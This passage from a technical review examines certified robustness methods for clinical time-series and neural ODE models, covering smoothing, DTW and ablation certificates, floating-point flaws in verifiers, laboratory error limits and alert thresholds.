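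Noise also affects rare measurements more than frequent ones. At σ = 0.5, each heart rate in the invented record gets noise with a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, but the network can average over six readings and reduce this to about 4. It cannot do the same for sodium, which has only one reading. Noise can also produce impossible values. A lactate of 2.0 mmol/L becomes negative in about 2% of the noisy copies.

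Adding noise only to the values leaves the mask and the times fixed, so the certificate does not cover deleted readings. The same method could cover small timestamp errors if the software also added noise to the times and then sorted the readings. Because the sorting would happen after the noise is added, the proof would still hold when two readings swap places. With timestamp noise of standard deviation 30 minutes and p = 0.9, the certificate would cover a shift of 38 minutes in one timestamp, or about two minutes in each of 400 timestamps, if the values stayed the same. This follows from the mathematics of smoothing, but no published study seems to have tried it on clinical records.

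### Raising the vote by reducing variance

More noise enlarges the radius only if the classifier still votes consistently. Dong and colleagues try to make the votes more consistent at the same noise level. If the margin between the winning class's score and its rival's is normally distributed over the noisy copies, with mean μ and standard deviation s, then p = Φ(μ/s), and the radius formula above becomes σμ/s. Halving the variance of the margin therefore enlarges the radius by 41%. Dong and colleagues use a different formula, but their radius also increases with p.

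A deep ensemble, a standard way to reduce variance, averages the scores of several separately trained networks. Dong and colleagues imitate this with one network. During training, they set a random 10% of each noisy series to zero. At prediction time, they apply five fixed masks of this kind to every noisy copy and average the five scores. If the scores under different masks have correlation ζ, averaging m of them multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m. With five masks and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.6, which would enlarge the radius by 29%. The masks must stay fixed because the proof requires the same input to give the same output.

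The tests used six public data sets, one from a sensor, two simulated and three of recorded movements. Each series has one variable, between 60 and 300 time steps and no missing values. The table shows the average certified radius and the accuracy for a convolutional network at σ = 0.4.

| Data set | Single network | Deep ensemble | Self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) |
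| CricketX | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) |
| CBF | 0.979 (100%) | 0.981 (100%) | 0.978 (99.9%) |
| SyntheticControl | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) |

The self-ensemble more than doubled the radius on ChlorineConcentration, matched the deep ensemble on CricketX and did worse than a single network on SyntheticControl. Training it took about a fifth as long as training the deep ensemble. Prediction takes no less computation, since 1,000 noisy copies with five masks each require 5,000 runs of the network.

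The large gain on ChlorineConcentration may be partly an artefact. At σ = 0.8, every combination of network and method scored between 55.9% and 56.8% on this three-class data set, as would happen if they nearly always predicted the most common class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has the largest certified radius that the sampling allows. Still, the self-ensemble resisted real attacks better on this data set. At σ = 0.4, PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.25 succeeded on 98% of inputs for an undefended network, 55% for a single smoothed network and 24% for the self-ensemble. With a limit of 1.0, PGD succeeded on 84% of inputs for the self-ensemble.

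The masks usually lowered the accuracy of a network with an LSTM component, for example from 72.6% to 68.7% on CricketX at σ = 0.4. Dong and colleagues attribute this to recurrent models being very sensitive to missing values. But their method replaces masked values with zero without marking them as missing in the network's input. GRU-D and the ODE-RNN receive an observation mask, so they might lose less accuracy.

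### Distances designed for time series

Small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distances do not always mean that two series look alike. In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) found altered series that were farther from the original, by these measures, than series from two different classes were from each other. Their method, TSA-STAT, instead limits how much an attack may change the series' statistical features. The attack applies a polynomial transformation, which produces altered series that adding a perturbation would miss. The certificate extends a noise-based method and gives each input its own bound δ on the features.

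Such a limit can allow clinically important changes. If the only features were the mean and the standard deviation, reversing the order of the invented patient's heart rates would change neither, but a rise from 92 to 115 would become a fall from 115 to 92. A hospital would want the model's prediction to change in that case. TSA-STAT also requires a fixed number of channels and time steps, and it cannot represent a mask or unevenly spaced times.

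Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches each time step in one series to a nearby step in the other, then adds up the remaining differences. Liu and colleagues certify anomaly detectors under this distance, using windows of 50 time steps and allowing matches up to four steps apart.

They start with an ℓ2 radius r from smoothing and make an allowance for warping. For each time step i, Δᵢ is the largest difference between its reading and any reading within four steps. Warping might hide a change of that size. Let R be the square root of the sum of the squared Δᵢ, and M the largest Δᵢ. The certified DTW radius is zero if r ≤ R, and otherwise

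$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M .$$

A series that changes a lot within a few steps therefore gets no certificate. For the invented patient's six hourly heart rates, R is about 2.07 standard deviations. With 1,000 samples at σ = 0.5, r cannot exceed 1.23, so the method could not certify this patient. The patient's heart rate is rising steadily, and hospitals most need reliable predictions for patients who are getting worse.

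The formula's result also seems too large. Suppose Δᵢ is 1 at two time steps and 0 elsewhere, and r is 2. Then R is 1.41, M is 1 and the formula gives 0.73. An attacker could change both readings by 1.41, for a total ℓ2 size of 2. This exceeds the hidden amount by 0.41 at each step, or 0.59 in total ℓ2 size. The paper's argument therefore supports only r − R, which is 0.59 here. Some of the reported radii, which reach 2.35 at σ = 0.5, are also larger than the stated 1,000 samples can support.

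The share of inputs with a nonzero radius, which does not depend on the disputed part of the formula, ranged from 10.6% to 99.9% across data sets and detectors. The 99.9% came from a detector of unusual card transactions whose F1 score, a measure of how well it finds anomalies, was only 0.003. A more useful result is 99.5% on water data, where the certified detector matched the original's F1 score of 0.513. DTW attacks with a budget of 1.0 reduced one detector's F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084 without a defence. With a defence, its score under attack was 0.948. That budget is larger than almost all the certified radii, so this result is empirical.

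DTW matches rows in order and ignores their timestamps, so it does not handle uneven measurement times. Moving the invented patient's first blood sample from 1:20 to 1:50 leaves the sequence of values unchanged, so the DTW distance is zero even though the ODE-RNN's state changes. DTW also shifts all variables together, so it does not suit a delay that affects only the laboratory.

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, consider a model that makes a new prediction at every step from the last w inputs. They limit the average change per input to ε over the whole stream and bound the loss of average performance, measured from 0 to 1, by

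$$w\,\psi(\epsilon), \qquad \psi(\epsilon) = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

Here erf is the Gauss error function, and the changes are bounded in ℓ2 norm. For ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, ψ is 0.08, so a model that reads two inputs at a time can lose at most 16 percentage points of accuracy. For a model that reads 24 hourly rows, the bound is 190 percentage points, which is useless because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100.

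The method needs only one noisy copy per prediction, whereas Kumar and colleagues put the usual number at around a million. The proof also covers an attacker who gives the same reading different values in different windows, the inconsistency that Su and colleagues identified in forecasting attacks. It therefore covers the weaker attacker who can change each reading only once.

An average over the stream is poorly suited to a bedside alarm. With an average limit of 0.1 over 100 hours, an attacker could leave 99 hours unchanged and change one by 10. The certificate could hold even if the model missed the one alarm that mattered. Kumar and colleagues tested the certificate on spoken digits and on movements recorded by wearable sensors, both sampled at regular intervals.

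### Deleted, added and altered readings

Other smoothing methods remove data at random instead of adding noise. Randomized ablation classifies many copies of an input, each of which keeps a random subset of the entries and marks the rest as absent. It certifies that changing a limited number of entries by any amount cannot overturn the vote among the copies. Deletion-based smoothing removes entries from the sequence instead of marking them as absent, so it can also cover attacks that delete or insert entries.

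Either method could be adapted to patient records by keeping each reading with probability q. The software would have to compute the mask, the elapsed times and any imputed values after thinning the record, so that no trace of the removed readings reaches the model. If an attack affects k readings, a thinned copy contains none of them with probability β = (1 − q)ᵏ, and such a copy looks the same whether or not the attack took place.

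Suppose someone removes the invented patient's 4:40 lactate, the software keeps 20% of readings, and the model predicts "survives" for 70% of the thinned copies of the original record. The 4:40 lactate appears in 20% of those copies. In the worst case, the model predicts "survives" for all of them, so it makes the same prediction for only 50 of every 80 copies without the reading, or 62.5%. Thinning the tampered record produces copies with the same distribution as the copies without the reading, so "survives" is still the majority prediction.

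The same reasoning gives the share of votes, p, needed to certify a prediction against any attack on up to k readings. With two classes, p must exceed 1 − β/2 for deletions, 1/(2β) for additions and 1.5 − β for alterations.

| Readings kept | Readings attacked | Deleted | Added | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | impossible | impossible |
| 20% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.84 | impossible | impossible |
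| 10% | 5 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

An altered reading can have any value and any timestamp, because neither affects the copies that omit the reading. The method therefore covers large timestamp errors and misplaced decimal points, as long as they affect few readings. If losing one blood tube would remove a dozen results, the software could drop whole blood samples instead of single readings, so that the lost tube counts as one deletion.

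A drawback is that the model has to predict from a small fraction of an already sparse record. In addition, no single reading can move the vote by more than q. This limit makes the certificate possible, but it also prevents the model from relying heavily on any one laboratory result. If the software keeps 20% of readings, a very high lactate result cannot raise an alarm unless the other readings have already brought the vote within 20 percentage points of the alarm threshold, even though a doctor might act on that result alone.

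These conclusions are inferences from how the methods work. No published study seems to have tested ablation or deletion certificates on clinical time series, so it is unknown how accurate a model would remain after removing observations in this way.

### Sampling and invariant sets for neural ODEs

Random sampling can also estimate where a neural ODE's states may end up. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that takes a ball of possible starting states and looks for an ellipsoid that encloses all of them at a later time. The method samples points on the surface of the ball, solves the equation from each one, and uses gradient descent to find starting states that end as far as possible from the centre.

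Each sampled starting state also limits where nearby ones can end. Suppose the farthest endpoint so far is 0.80 from the centre, and the user accepts an ellipsoid 10% larger, with radius 0.88. Another starting state ends at distance 0.50, and the distance between nearby paths grows by at most a factor of 2. No starting state within (0.88 − 0.50)/2 = 0.19 of it can end outside the ellipsoid. The search continues until these neighbourhoods are large enough to give the required confidence, such as 99%. Because the method starts from the original ball for each later time, its errors do not accumulate from step to step as they do with interval bounds.

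Gruenbacher and colleagues write that the method scales to large neural ODEs, but they report no experiments, and their upper bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension n. The bound is proportional to (δ₀/r)²ⁿ, where δ₀ is the radius of the ball and r is the radius of the smallest neighbourhood that a sample is certain to cover. If r is half of δ₀, this factor is 16 in two dimensions and about a trillion in the 20 dimensions of the hospital model's decoder. The search may stop well before it reaches the bound.

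A later method, GoTube, also estimates the spreading factor from samples. *TubeDAgger* (2025), a paper on training control policies with fewer expert interventions, describes GoTube as suitable for high-dimensional systems. For a latent ODE, both GoTube and the earlier method would still need a ball that contains every starting state the encoder can produce from the allowed records.

Forward invariance avoids following paths through time. A set of states is forward invariant if a path that enters it can never leave. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, train a neural ODE so that its paths point inwards everywhere on the boundary of such a set. (This Huang did not write the study of misleading gradients.) They define the set by a function V that is larger for states farther from the target, and require at each boundary state that

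$$\frac{dV}{dt} \;\le\; -\,\epsilon\, L_V\, L_f .$$

L_V limits how fast V can change with the state, and L_f limits how fast the dynamics can change with the input. In the image classifiers, L_V is √2 and L_f is 1. If V falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the boundary, the input can change by up to 0.21 in ℓ2 norm without letting any path escape. To check the whole boundary, the verifier tests a grid of points and bounds the result in the neighbourhood around each one.

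Huang and colleagues certified a controller that keeps a two-wheeled vehicle balanced when its physical parameters vary by up to 2%. On handwritten digits, they certified 95.75% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and 81.65% at 0.2. On CIFAR-10, they certified 42.27% of test images at a radius of 0.141, and accuracy on clean images was 78.34%. A version without limits on L_f was more accurate on both clean and attacked images, but they could certify none of its predictions.

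An invariant set is attractive for irregular records because the state would stay inside it between updates, however long the gap between two readings. But an ODE-RNN's state jumps at every reading, and a proof would have to show that no jump leaves the set. The number of grid points also grows quickly with dimension, reaching 10²⁰ for ten points along each of 20 axes, although the verifier needs only those near the boundary. Huang and colleagues leave higher-dimensional neural ODEs to future work.

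### Coverage and clinical evidence

| Method | Changes covered | Kind of guarantee | Uneven times | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation (GAINS) | Small changes to every value | Proof for each record | Yes, if fixed | PhysioNet 2012 |
| Gaussian smoothing, including the self-ensemble | Changes to values within an ℓ2 radius | Statistical, for each input | Possible, untested | None |
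| TSA-STAT | Changes within a limit on statistical features | Noise-based bound for each input | No | None |
| DTW certificate | Changes to values after nearby steps are matched | Statistical, for each window; published radii doubtful | No | None |
| Streaming certificate | Limited average change over a stream | Bound on average performance | No | None |
| Ablation or deletion smoothing | A few deleted, added or altered readings | Statistical, for each record | Possible, untested | None |
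| Stochastic reachability | Starting states within a ball | Statistical, for the set of later states | Decoder only | None |
| FI-ODE | Input changes within an ℓ2 radius | Proof that the state stays in a set | Between readings only, untested | None |

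## Whether a proof covers the software that runs

The methods compared so far prove properties of a mathematical function that turns normalised numbers into a forecast or a class. A hospital runs a longer chain of data feed, unit conversion, clipping, sometimes imputation, normalisation, the network, its solver and an alert rule. A mistake anywhere in that chain can cause a wrong alert even if the certificate is correct.

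### One potassium result, from laboratory to alert

Suppose the laboratory measures the invented patient's potassium at 5.6 mmol/L. Potassium in the training patients averaged 4.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the network receives (5.6 − 4.1)/0.5 = 3.0. A certificate at ε = 0.1 covers inputs from 2.9 to 3.1, or 5.55 to 5.65 mmol/L. The software raises an alert if it forecasts potassium above 6.0.

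| Step | Possible error | Covered at ε = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Result is off by 0.04 mmol/L | Yes |
| Data feed | Feed sends the time of the report, not of the blood sample | No |
| Unit conversion | Software reads 21.9 mg/dL, the same concentration, as 21.9 mmol/L | No |
| Imputation, if any | Result goes missing and an estimate replaces it | No |
| Normalisation | Hospital substitutes its own average and standard deviation | No |
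| Network and solver | Small input errors combine in the worst way | Yes, in exact arithmetic and with the verified solver |
| Alert rule | Forecast moves from 5.9 to 6.1 | Only if the proven limits on the forecast lie on one side of 6.0 |

If the laboratory reports potassium to one decimal place, rounding alone can shift the result by 0.05 mmol/L, which is the whole allowance for laboratory error.

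Clipping would not catch the unit error, because Zeqiri and colleagues clip only temperature, urine, white blood cell count and pH. A potassium of 21.9 would reach the network as 35.6 standard deviations above average. Clipping can also hide a mistake. They limit temperature to between 32 and 45 °C, so a normal 98.6 °F entered without conversion would become a fever of 45 °C. Clipping never moves two values further apart, so it does not make small errors worse.

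The proof covers the normalisation constants too. With a local average of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the same 5.6 mmol/L becomes 2.17, well outside the certified range. The constants also determine what ε means for each variable. Zeqiri and colleagues rescale oxygen saturation to between 0 and 1 instead of dividing by its standard deviation. If 1 stands for 100%, a radius of 0.1 is 10 percentage points, so the proof covers a fall from 95% to 85%, which a doctor would not consider small.

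### Inputs that the GAINS proof leaves fixed

The GAINS certificates appear to hold the measurement times, the observation mask and six background variables fixed. Zeqiri and colleagues never state this outright, but they describe perturbing only the measured values.

The evidence is strongest that the times are held fixed. The encoder takes one Euler step across each gap between readings, and the paper notes that this gives it only one possible trajectory. If the times could vary, the step lengths would too, and there would be infinitely many possible trajectories.

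The paper does not describe any change within the allowed region that adds or removes a reading. The network seems to receive no mask, so each empty cell must hold some number. If that number is 0, the average after normalisation, deleting the potassium result moves the input from 3.0 to 0, a change 30 times the certified radius.

The six background variables, which include age, coma score and ventilation, set the encoder's initial state. The coma-score entry is the average of the recorded scores, or 0 if there are none. If a patient's only score is 15 and the feed loses it, the entry drops to 0, which is impossible on a scale that runs from 3 to 15. The ventilation entry is 1 if the input contains a ventilation record and 0 otherwise, so a range of ±0.1 around it would include no other value the entry can take.

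The commands that SRI Lab, ETH Zurich lists with the code are consistent with this reading. They set the error tolerance, the training radius and the forecast gap, but include no setting that limits changes to times, missing entries or background variables. The lab does not state in its instructions that these inputs are fixed, so anyone relying on a certificate would need to check the source code to confirm it.

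### Rounding errors inside a certified region

Computers keep about seven significant digits in 32-bit arithmetic and 16 in 64-bit arithmetic. They round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that run in parallel, so the order can depend on the hardware and can change between runs.

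Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these errors to find counterexamples to robustness proofs for image classifiers. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier designed either to prove robustness or to find a counterexample. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify only just certified it, then found the allowed change that brought the network closest to misclassifying it. Starting from that changed image, they altered pixels at random by up to two ten-millionths of the brightness range. Across 64 images and five standard ways of running the network, they found a misclassified image inside the certified region in 82 of 320 cases.

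Jia and Rinard deliberately dimmed the images to bring them close to the limit of what MIPVerify could certify. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the dimmed versions. Loose bounds therefore give some protection against rounding errors, and probably protect GAINS too. Jia and Rinard also defeated CROWN, but only with a network they had built for the purpose.

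Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, produced false certificates without dimming images or building special networks. For one conventionally trained classifier of handwritten digits, they found misclassified versions of 9,671 test images, then ran a verifier on each original image with a radius equal to the size of the change. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the images, or 15.8%. Their attacks on randomized smoothing succeeded on up to 21.1% of images, although the stated failure probability was 0.1%.

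These rates overstate the danger for a hospital. Jin and colleagues matched the radius to each image's known failure, whereas a certificate at a fixed ε = 0.1 fails in this way only if the true limit lies within a rounding error of 0.1. They also measured the size of each change in rounded arithmetic, and when they used guaranteed bounds instead for a set of linear classifiers, the highest success rate fell from 23.2% to 0.16%. Many of the violations would mean that a guarantee for lactate errors up to 0.2 mmol/L fails at 0.2000000001, which makes no difference to a patient. However, subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not always fix the problem, because Jin and colleagues also constructed a linear classifier whose radius was wrong by about 1,000.

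### Networks that behave differently on another machine

A verifier can account for its own rounding and still be wrong about the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact mathematical output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed software can produce. For the sum (1 + 1) + 2²⁴, computed in that order, interval arithmetic gives an interval containing only 2²⁴ + 2. Software that starts with 2²⁴ and adds each 1 separately in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic returns 2²⁴, which is outside that interval.

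To exploit this, they added a hidden calculation to a classifier of handwritten digits. One version computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is 2²⁴ or 2⁵³, to detect the precision of the arithmetic. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another version, whose result depends on the order of additions, was run in PyTorch on a graphics processor. The network's accuracy was 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

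Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including DeepPoly, whose linear bounds GAINS extends. All eight missed the precision trigger and the hardest of the three order triggers, though that order trigger never fired in the eight computing environments they tried. Because they built these networks to deceive verifiers, the results don't show how often verifiers fail on ordinary models. The results matter most when a hospital buys a model from a supplier it does not trust and the verifier runs on a different machine from the model.

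Neural ODEs may be more vulnerable to rounding errors than these classifiers, because a tiny error can change a solver decision. In the earlier example, the output jumps when the error score passes 1 and the solver rejects its first step. If rounding lowered the verifier's upper bound on the score from just above 1 to just below it, the trajectory graph would omit the rejected step and everything that follows from it. Zeqiri and colleagues don't describe any allowance for rounding in their bounds, and nobody seems to have tested GAINS for this fault.

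### Repairs and what they cost

Outward rounding fixes errors in the verifier's own arithmetic by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. When Jin and colleagues applied it to random linear classifiers, the success rate of their attack fell from around 50% to zero. Outward rounding takes extra computation and makes the limits slightly wider, which could add up over a long patient record. It also does not guarantee that the limits contain the output of software that adds numbers in a different order.

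Exact arithmetic would avoid rounding, but both the verifier and the deployed network would have to use it. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered it and expected exact verification to be too slow. They also suggested restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed amounts. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.001 and the hardware error is below 0.0005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the correct result. This requires a different network, and there is less research on training and verifying such networks.

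Verified inference code would come with a proof that it performs the operations the verifier assumed, in the same order and with the same precision and rounding. For sums, Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the software's result when the order of addition is fixed and the verifier uses the same order. A hospital would then have to give up parallel sums whose order varies, and either keep the processor, library and batch size unchanged or verify again after each change. If any order were possible, the verifier would have to find the worst one. Szász and colleagues suspect this is NP-hard, as exact verification already is.

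### A different solver needs a new proof

Changing the solver can alter a forecast much more than rounding does. The GAINS certificates apply to the DOPRI5 method with a tolerance of 0.005, a minimum step of 0.02, and a rule that doubles, keeps or halves the step. They also depend on the stored first step. An ordinary latent ODE program calculates the first step for each patient, so with the same weights it would run a different function from the certified one.

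The earlier example solved dz/dt = −z with a first step of 0.5 and a tolerance of 1/8, and the proven range was 0.225 to 0.309. The table shows how other settings change the output for a starting value of 1.1.

| Solver | Output | Inside the proven range? |
|---|---|---|
| As verified | 0.309 | Yes |
| First step of 0.4 | 0.317 | No |
| Tolerance of 1/16 | 0.348 | No |
| Exact solution | 0.405 | No |

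Halving the tolerance brings the output closer to the exact solution but takes it outside the proven range. A forecast that passes by a wide margin might still pass at the hospital model's tighter tolerance. Proving this would require a bound on the difference between the two solvers. Sayed so far has such a bound only for a single Euler step.

Batching can change the result even when the solver settings stay the same. During training, Zeqiri and colleagues process patients in batches and add every patient's measurement times to every record, leaving the new rows empty. If the encoder takes a step at each added time, it crosses a 40-minute gap in several short steps instead of one. For a state that decays at a rate of 0.5 per hour, one Euler step of 40 minutes leaves 66.7% of it, and two steps of 20 minutes leave 69.4%. If a hospital used the same batching at the bedside, a patient's forecast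 could therefore depend on who else was in the batch. A certificate computed for that patient's record alone would not cover these differences.

Retraining also voids every certificate, because the proof uses the network's exact parameters. Results vary widely between training runs, so the share of records certified before retraining is not a reliable estimate of the share that can be certified afterward.

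### When some certificates are wrong by chance

A certificate from randomized smoothing can be wrong by chance even if the software does what the proof assumes. With an error probability of 0.001 per patient, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates may be wrong on average, and nothing identifies which ones. A particular group can have more errors than this average. If the errors are independent and occur at the full allowed rate, about one in 20 groups of this size will have more than 15 wrong certificates.

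A wrong certificate overstates the radius, but this harms a patient only if an error in the record falls beyond the true radius but within the stated one, and changes the prediction. The chance of receiving at least one wrong certificate grows with repeated use, reaching up to 4.7% for a patient who gets a new certificate every hour for 48 hours. Staff who repeat the sampling until a record passes also raise the chance of a wrong certificate for that record, to nearly 0.3% after three attempts.

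Reducing the error probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 shrinks the certified radius only slightly. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies that all receive the same prediction, the largest possible radius falls from 1.23 to 1.10, while the expected number of wrong certificates among 10,000 falls from at most 10 to at most 0.01. More sampling cannot correct a wrong unit or a changed normalisation constant, and such a fault can affect every patient.

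## What a certificate is worth in clinical use

Even a correct certificate for the exact function a hospital runs protects patients only if ε covers the errors that occur in practice and the bounds guarantee that those errors would not change the decision staff make.

### The certified radius in clinical units

US regulators limit how far a laboratory result may be from the truth. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a testing programme sends medical laboratories at least five samples three times a year and compares their results with target values. The largest acceptable error, listed in the online federal regulations (eCFR), is 4 mmol/L for sodium, 0.3 mmol/L for potassium, and for creatinine 0.2 mg/dL or 10%, whichever is greater.

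Dividing a limit by the variable's standard deviation gives the radius ε needed to cover it. With the standard deviation of 5 mmol/L assumed earlier for sodium, ε = 0.1 covers an error of 0.5 mmol/L, and covering the full 4 mmol/L would take ε = 0.8. Zeqiri and colleagues tested no ε above 0.2. They do not report the standard deviations of their PhysioNet variables, so the table uses the values assumed earlier for sodium and potassium and typical intensive-care values for the rest.

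| Measurement | Standard deviation | Change at ε = 0.1 | Laboratory limit | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 5 mmol/L | 0.5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Potassium | 0.5 mmol/L | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Creatinine, at 5.0 mg/dL | 1.3 mg/dL | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Platelets, at 200 thousand/µL | 148 thousand/µL | 15 | 50 | 0.34 |
| Creatinine, at 1.0 mg/dL | 1.3 mg/dL | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Total bilirubin, at 1.0 mg/dL | 4.3 mg/dL | 0.43 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
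| Urea nitrogen, at 20 mg/dL | 26 mg/dL | 2.6 | 2 | 0.08 |

A radius of 0.1 covers the whole permitted error for bilirubin and urea nitrogen at these levels, but only an eighth of it for sodium. The body keeps sodium and potassium within narrow ranges, so even a modest laboratory error is large compared with the differences between patients. Bilirubin and urea nitrogen vary widely in intensive care because some patients have failing livers or kidneys, and their values widen the scale used for all patients. For a patient with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 13%.

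The radii also depend on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 0.7 mmol/L for potassium, the radius needed would fall from 0.60 to 0.43, which is still more than twice the largest radius tested.

According to CMS, which oversees these rules, new CLIA limits apply in testing from January 2025. Westgard's *2025 CLIA Acceptance Limits for Proficiency Testing* lists the old and new values. The limit for potassium fell from 0.5 to 0.3 mmol/L, and the limit for creatinine fell from 0.3 mg/dL or 15% to 0.2 mg/dL or 10%. Sodium stayed at 4 mmol/L. The routine chemistry list has no limit for lactate, so a developer would have to take the radius for lactate from the analyser's specifications.

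Most results are much closer to the truth than the limits require. Suppose a laboratory's sodium errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mmol/L. Only about one result in 16,000 would be wrong by more than 4 mmol/L, but 62% would be wrong by more than the 0.5 mmol/L that ε = 0.1 covers. A radius of 0.4 would cover the error in 95% of single results. But a certificate applies only if the error in every reading in the record is within the radius, and 37% of records with ten sodium results would have at least one error outside it.

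A developer could give each variable its own radius, such as 0.8 for sodium and 0.1 for urea nitrogen, since bound propagation works just as well when the input ranges have different widths. The commands that SRI Lab lists for the hospital models have no option for this. Nobody seems to have trained or verified a latent ODE with radii taken from laboratory limits, so it is unknown how much forecast accuracy would be lost.

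### When the radius is too large

Oxygen saturation has the opposite problem. On the 0-to-1 scale that Zeqiri and colleagues use for it, ε = 0.1 probably means ten percentage points. If saturation has a standard deviation of three points, that is 3.3 standard deviations, 33 times the allowance for sodium. But neither the paper nor SRI Lab's instructions specify exactly how the software scaled the values. If it stretched 50% to 100% over the whole 0-to-1 interval, 0.1 would be five points.

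They treat the inspired oxygen fraction, the share of oxygen in the gas a patient breathes, the same way. Room air is 21% oxygen. A radius of 0.1 could raise that to 31%, which would make a patient breathing room air look like one who needs extra oxygen.

A certificate over such a wide range can be a bad sign. If the verifier proves that a fall in saturation from 95% to 85% hardly moves the forecast, the model is nearly ignoring a change that would bring a nurse to the bedside. A higher certified share at ε = 0.1 is welcome for sodium, because no doctor would treat 138 and 138.5 mmol/L differently, but for saturation it may partly measure how insensitive the model is to useful information. A sensible radius should therefore be at least as large as the instrument's error and smaller than the smallest change that matters clinically. Some variables may have no such radius. A measurement error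 of 0.3 mmol/L is acceptable for potassium, yet a rise of that size can matter in a patient whose potassium is already high.

### A forecast near an alert threshold

A hospital usually acts on a forecast when it crosses a threshold, and a forecast can pass Zeqiri and colleagues' test even if an allowed change to the input moves it across that threshold.

Suppose staff receive an alert whenever the model forecasts a lactate above 4.0 mmol/L. For the invented patient at 11:00 it forecasts 3.95, so there is no alert. The laboratory then measures 3.0. With a standard deviation of 2 mmol/L, the error is 0.475 standard deviations, and the test tolerates errors up to

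$$0.01 + 1.1 \times 0.475 = 0.5325$$

standard deviations, or about 1.06 mmol/L. If the verifier's limits on the forecast are 3.85 and 4.05, the largest possible error is 1.05 mmol/L and the forecast passes. But the certificate does not rule out a record within ε that raises the forecast to 4.05 and sets off a false alert.

The same limits can certify the alert decision directly if both are on the same side of 4.0. Unlike the error test, this check does not need the 11:00 measurement, so software could run it when making the forecast and mark the alert as certain or uncertain.

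Even when nearly all decisions are certified, a large share of the alerts may not be. Suppose lactate forecasts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 mmol/L, and the verifier's limits are 0.1 mmol/L above and below each forecast. The model alerts for 2.3% of patients. Only 1.1% of all decisions are uncertain, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 98.9% as certified. But the uncertain decisions are all within 0.1 mmol/L of the alert threshold. An allowed change could remove about a fifth of the alerts, or add about a quarter as many new ones.

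Some alert systems flag a fixed share of patients instead of using a fixed score cutoff, so whether a patient is flagged also depends on the other patients' scores. If errors can move every score by up to r, they can also move the cutoff by up to r. A decision is therefore safe only when the patient's score is more than 2r from the cutoff. A certificate computed for one record with the others held fixed does not account for the shift in the cutoff.

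Hospitals may also want to move the threshold as staffing changes. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a service with limited capacity in which alerts make people more likely to receive care. In its example, 100 people each have a 10% chance of requesting care without an alert and a 60% chance with one. Alerting the 40 at highest risk produces 30 requests on average. If staff can see 40 people, ten places go unused, and it is better to alert the top 60. If staff can see only ten, it is best to alert the top 30, because with more alerts lower-risk people take places from higher-risk ones, but this raises the average risk of the people seen only from about 0.70 to 0.71.

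A pass or fail result for one decision threshold is of little use once the hospital changes that threshold. If the software stores the verifier's upper and lower bounds on the model's output for each patient, it can check the decision against a new threshold without running the verifier again.

Chan and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to a sepsis warning system at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. They measured benefit as the number of patients who need care and receive it, and found that commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit achieved by the best threshold. A model with an AUC of 0.806 could outperform one with 0.826 by up to 22.8% if each used its own best threshold. These figures come from a model of staff behaviour. Its baseline version assumes that places go to requesters at random, which fits a booking system better than a ward where nurses judge who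 is sickest, though an extension relaxes this assumption. The result is still a reason not to judge certified training by average error alone. The 20% rise in error at the 6-hour gap could affect alerts a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether it falls on patients near the threshold.

A fairer comparison would set both models to catch the same share of deteriorating patients and then count false alarms. *SepsisLens* (Ou and Li, 2026) does this for undefended sepsis models. At thresholds chosen on validation data, GRU-D and two other models caught more cases than Ou and Li's model but had false alarm rates 1.8 to 2.1 times as high. At matched recall (the share of sepsis stays with at least one alert before onset), Ou and Li's model had the fewest false alarms. Nobody seems to have made this comparison between a conventionally trained model and a certified one.

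### Who would alter a record, and how

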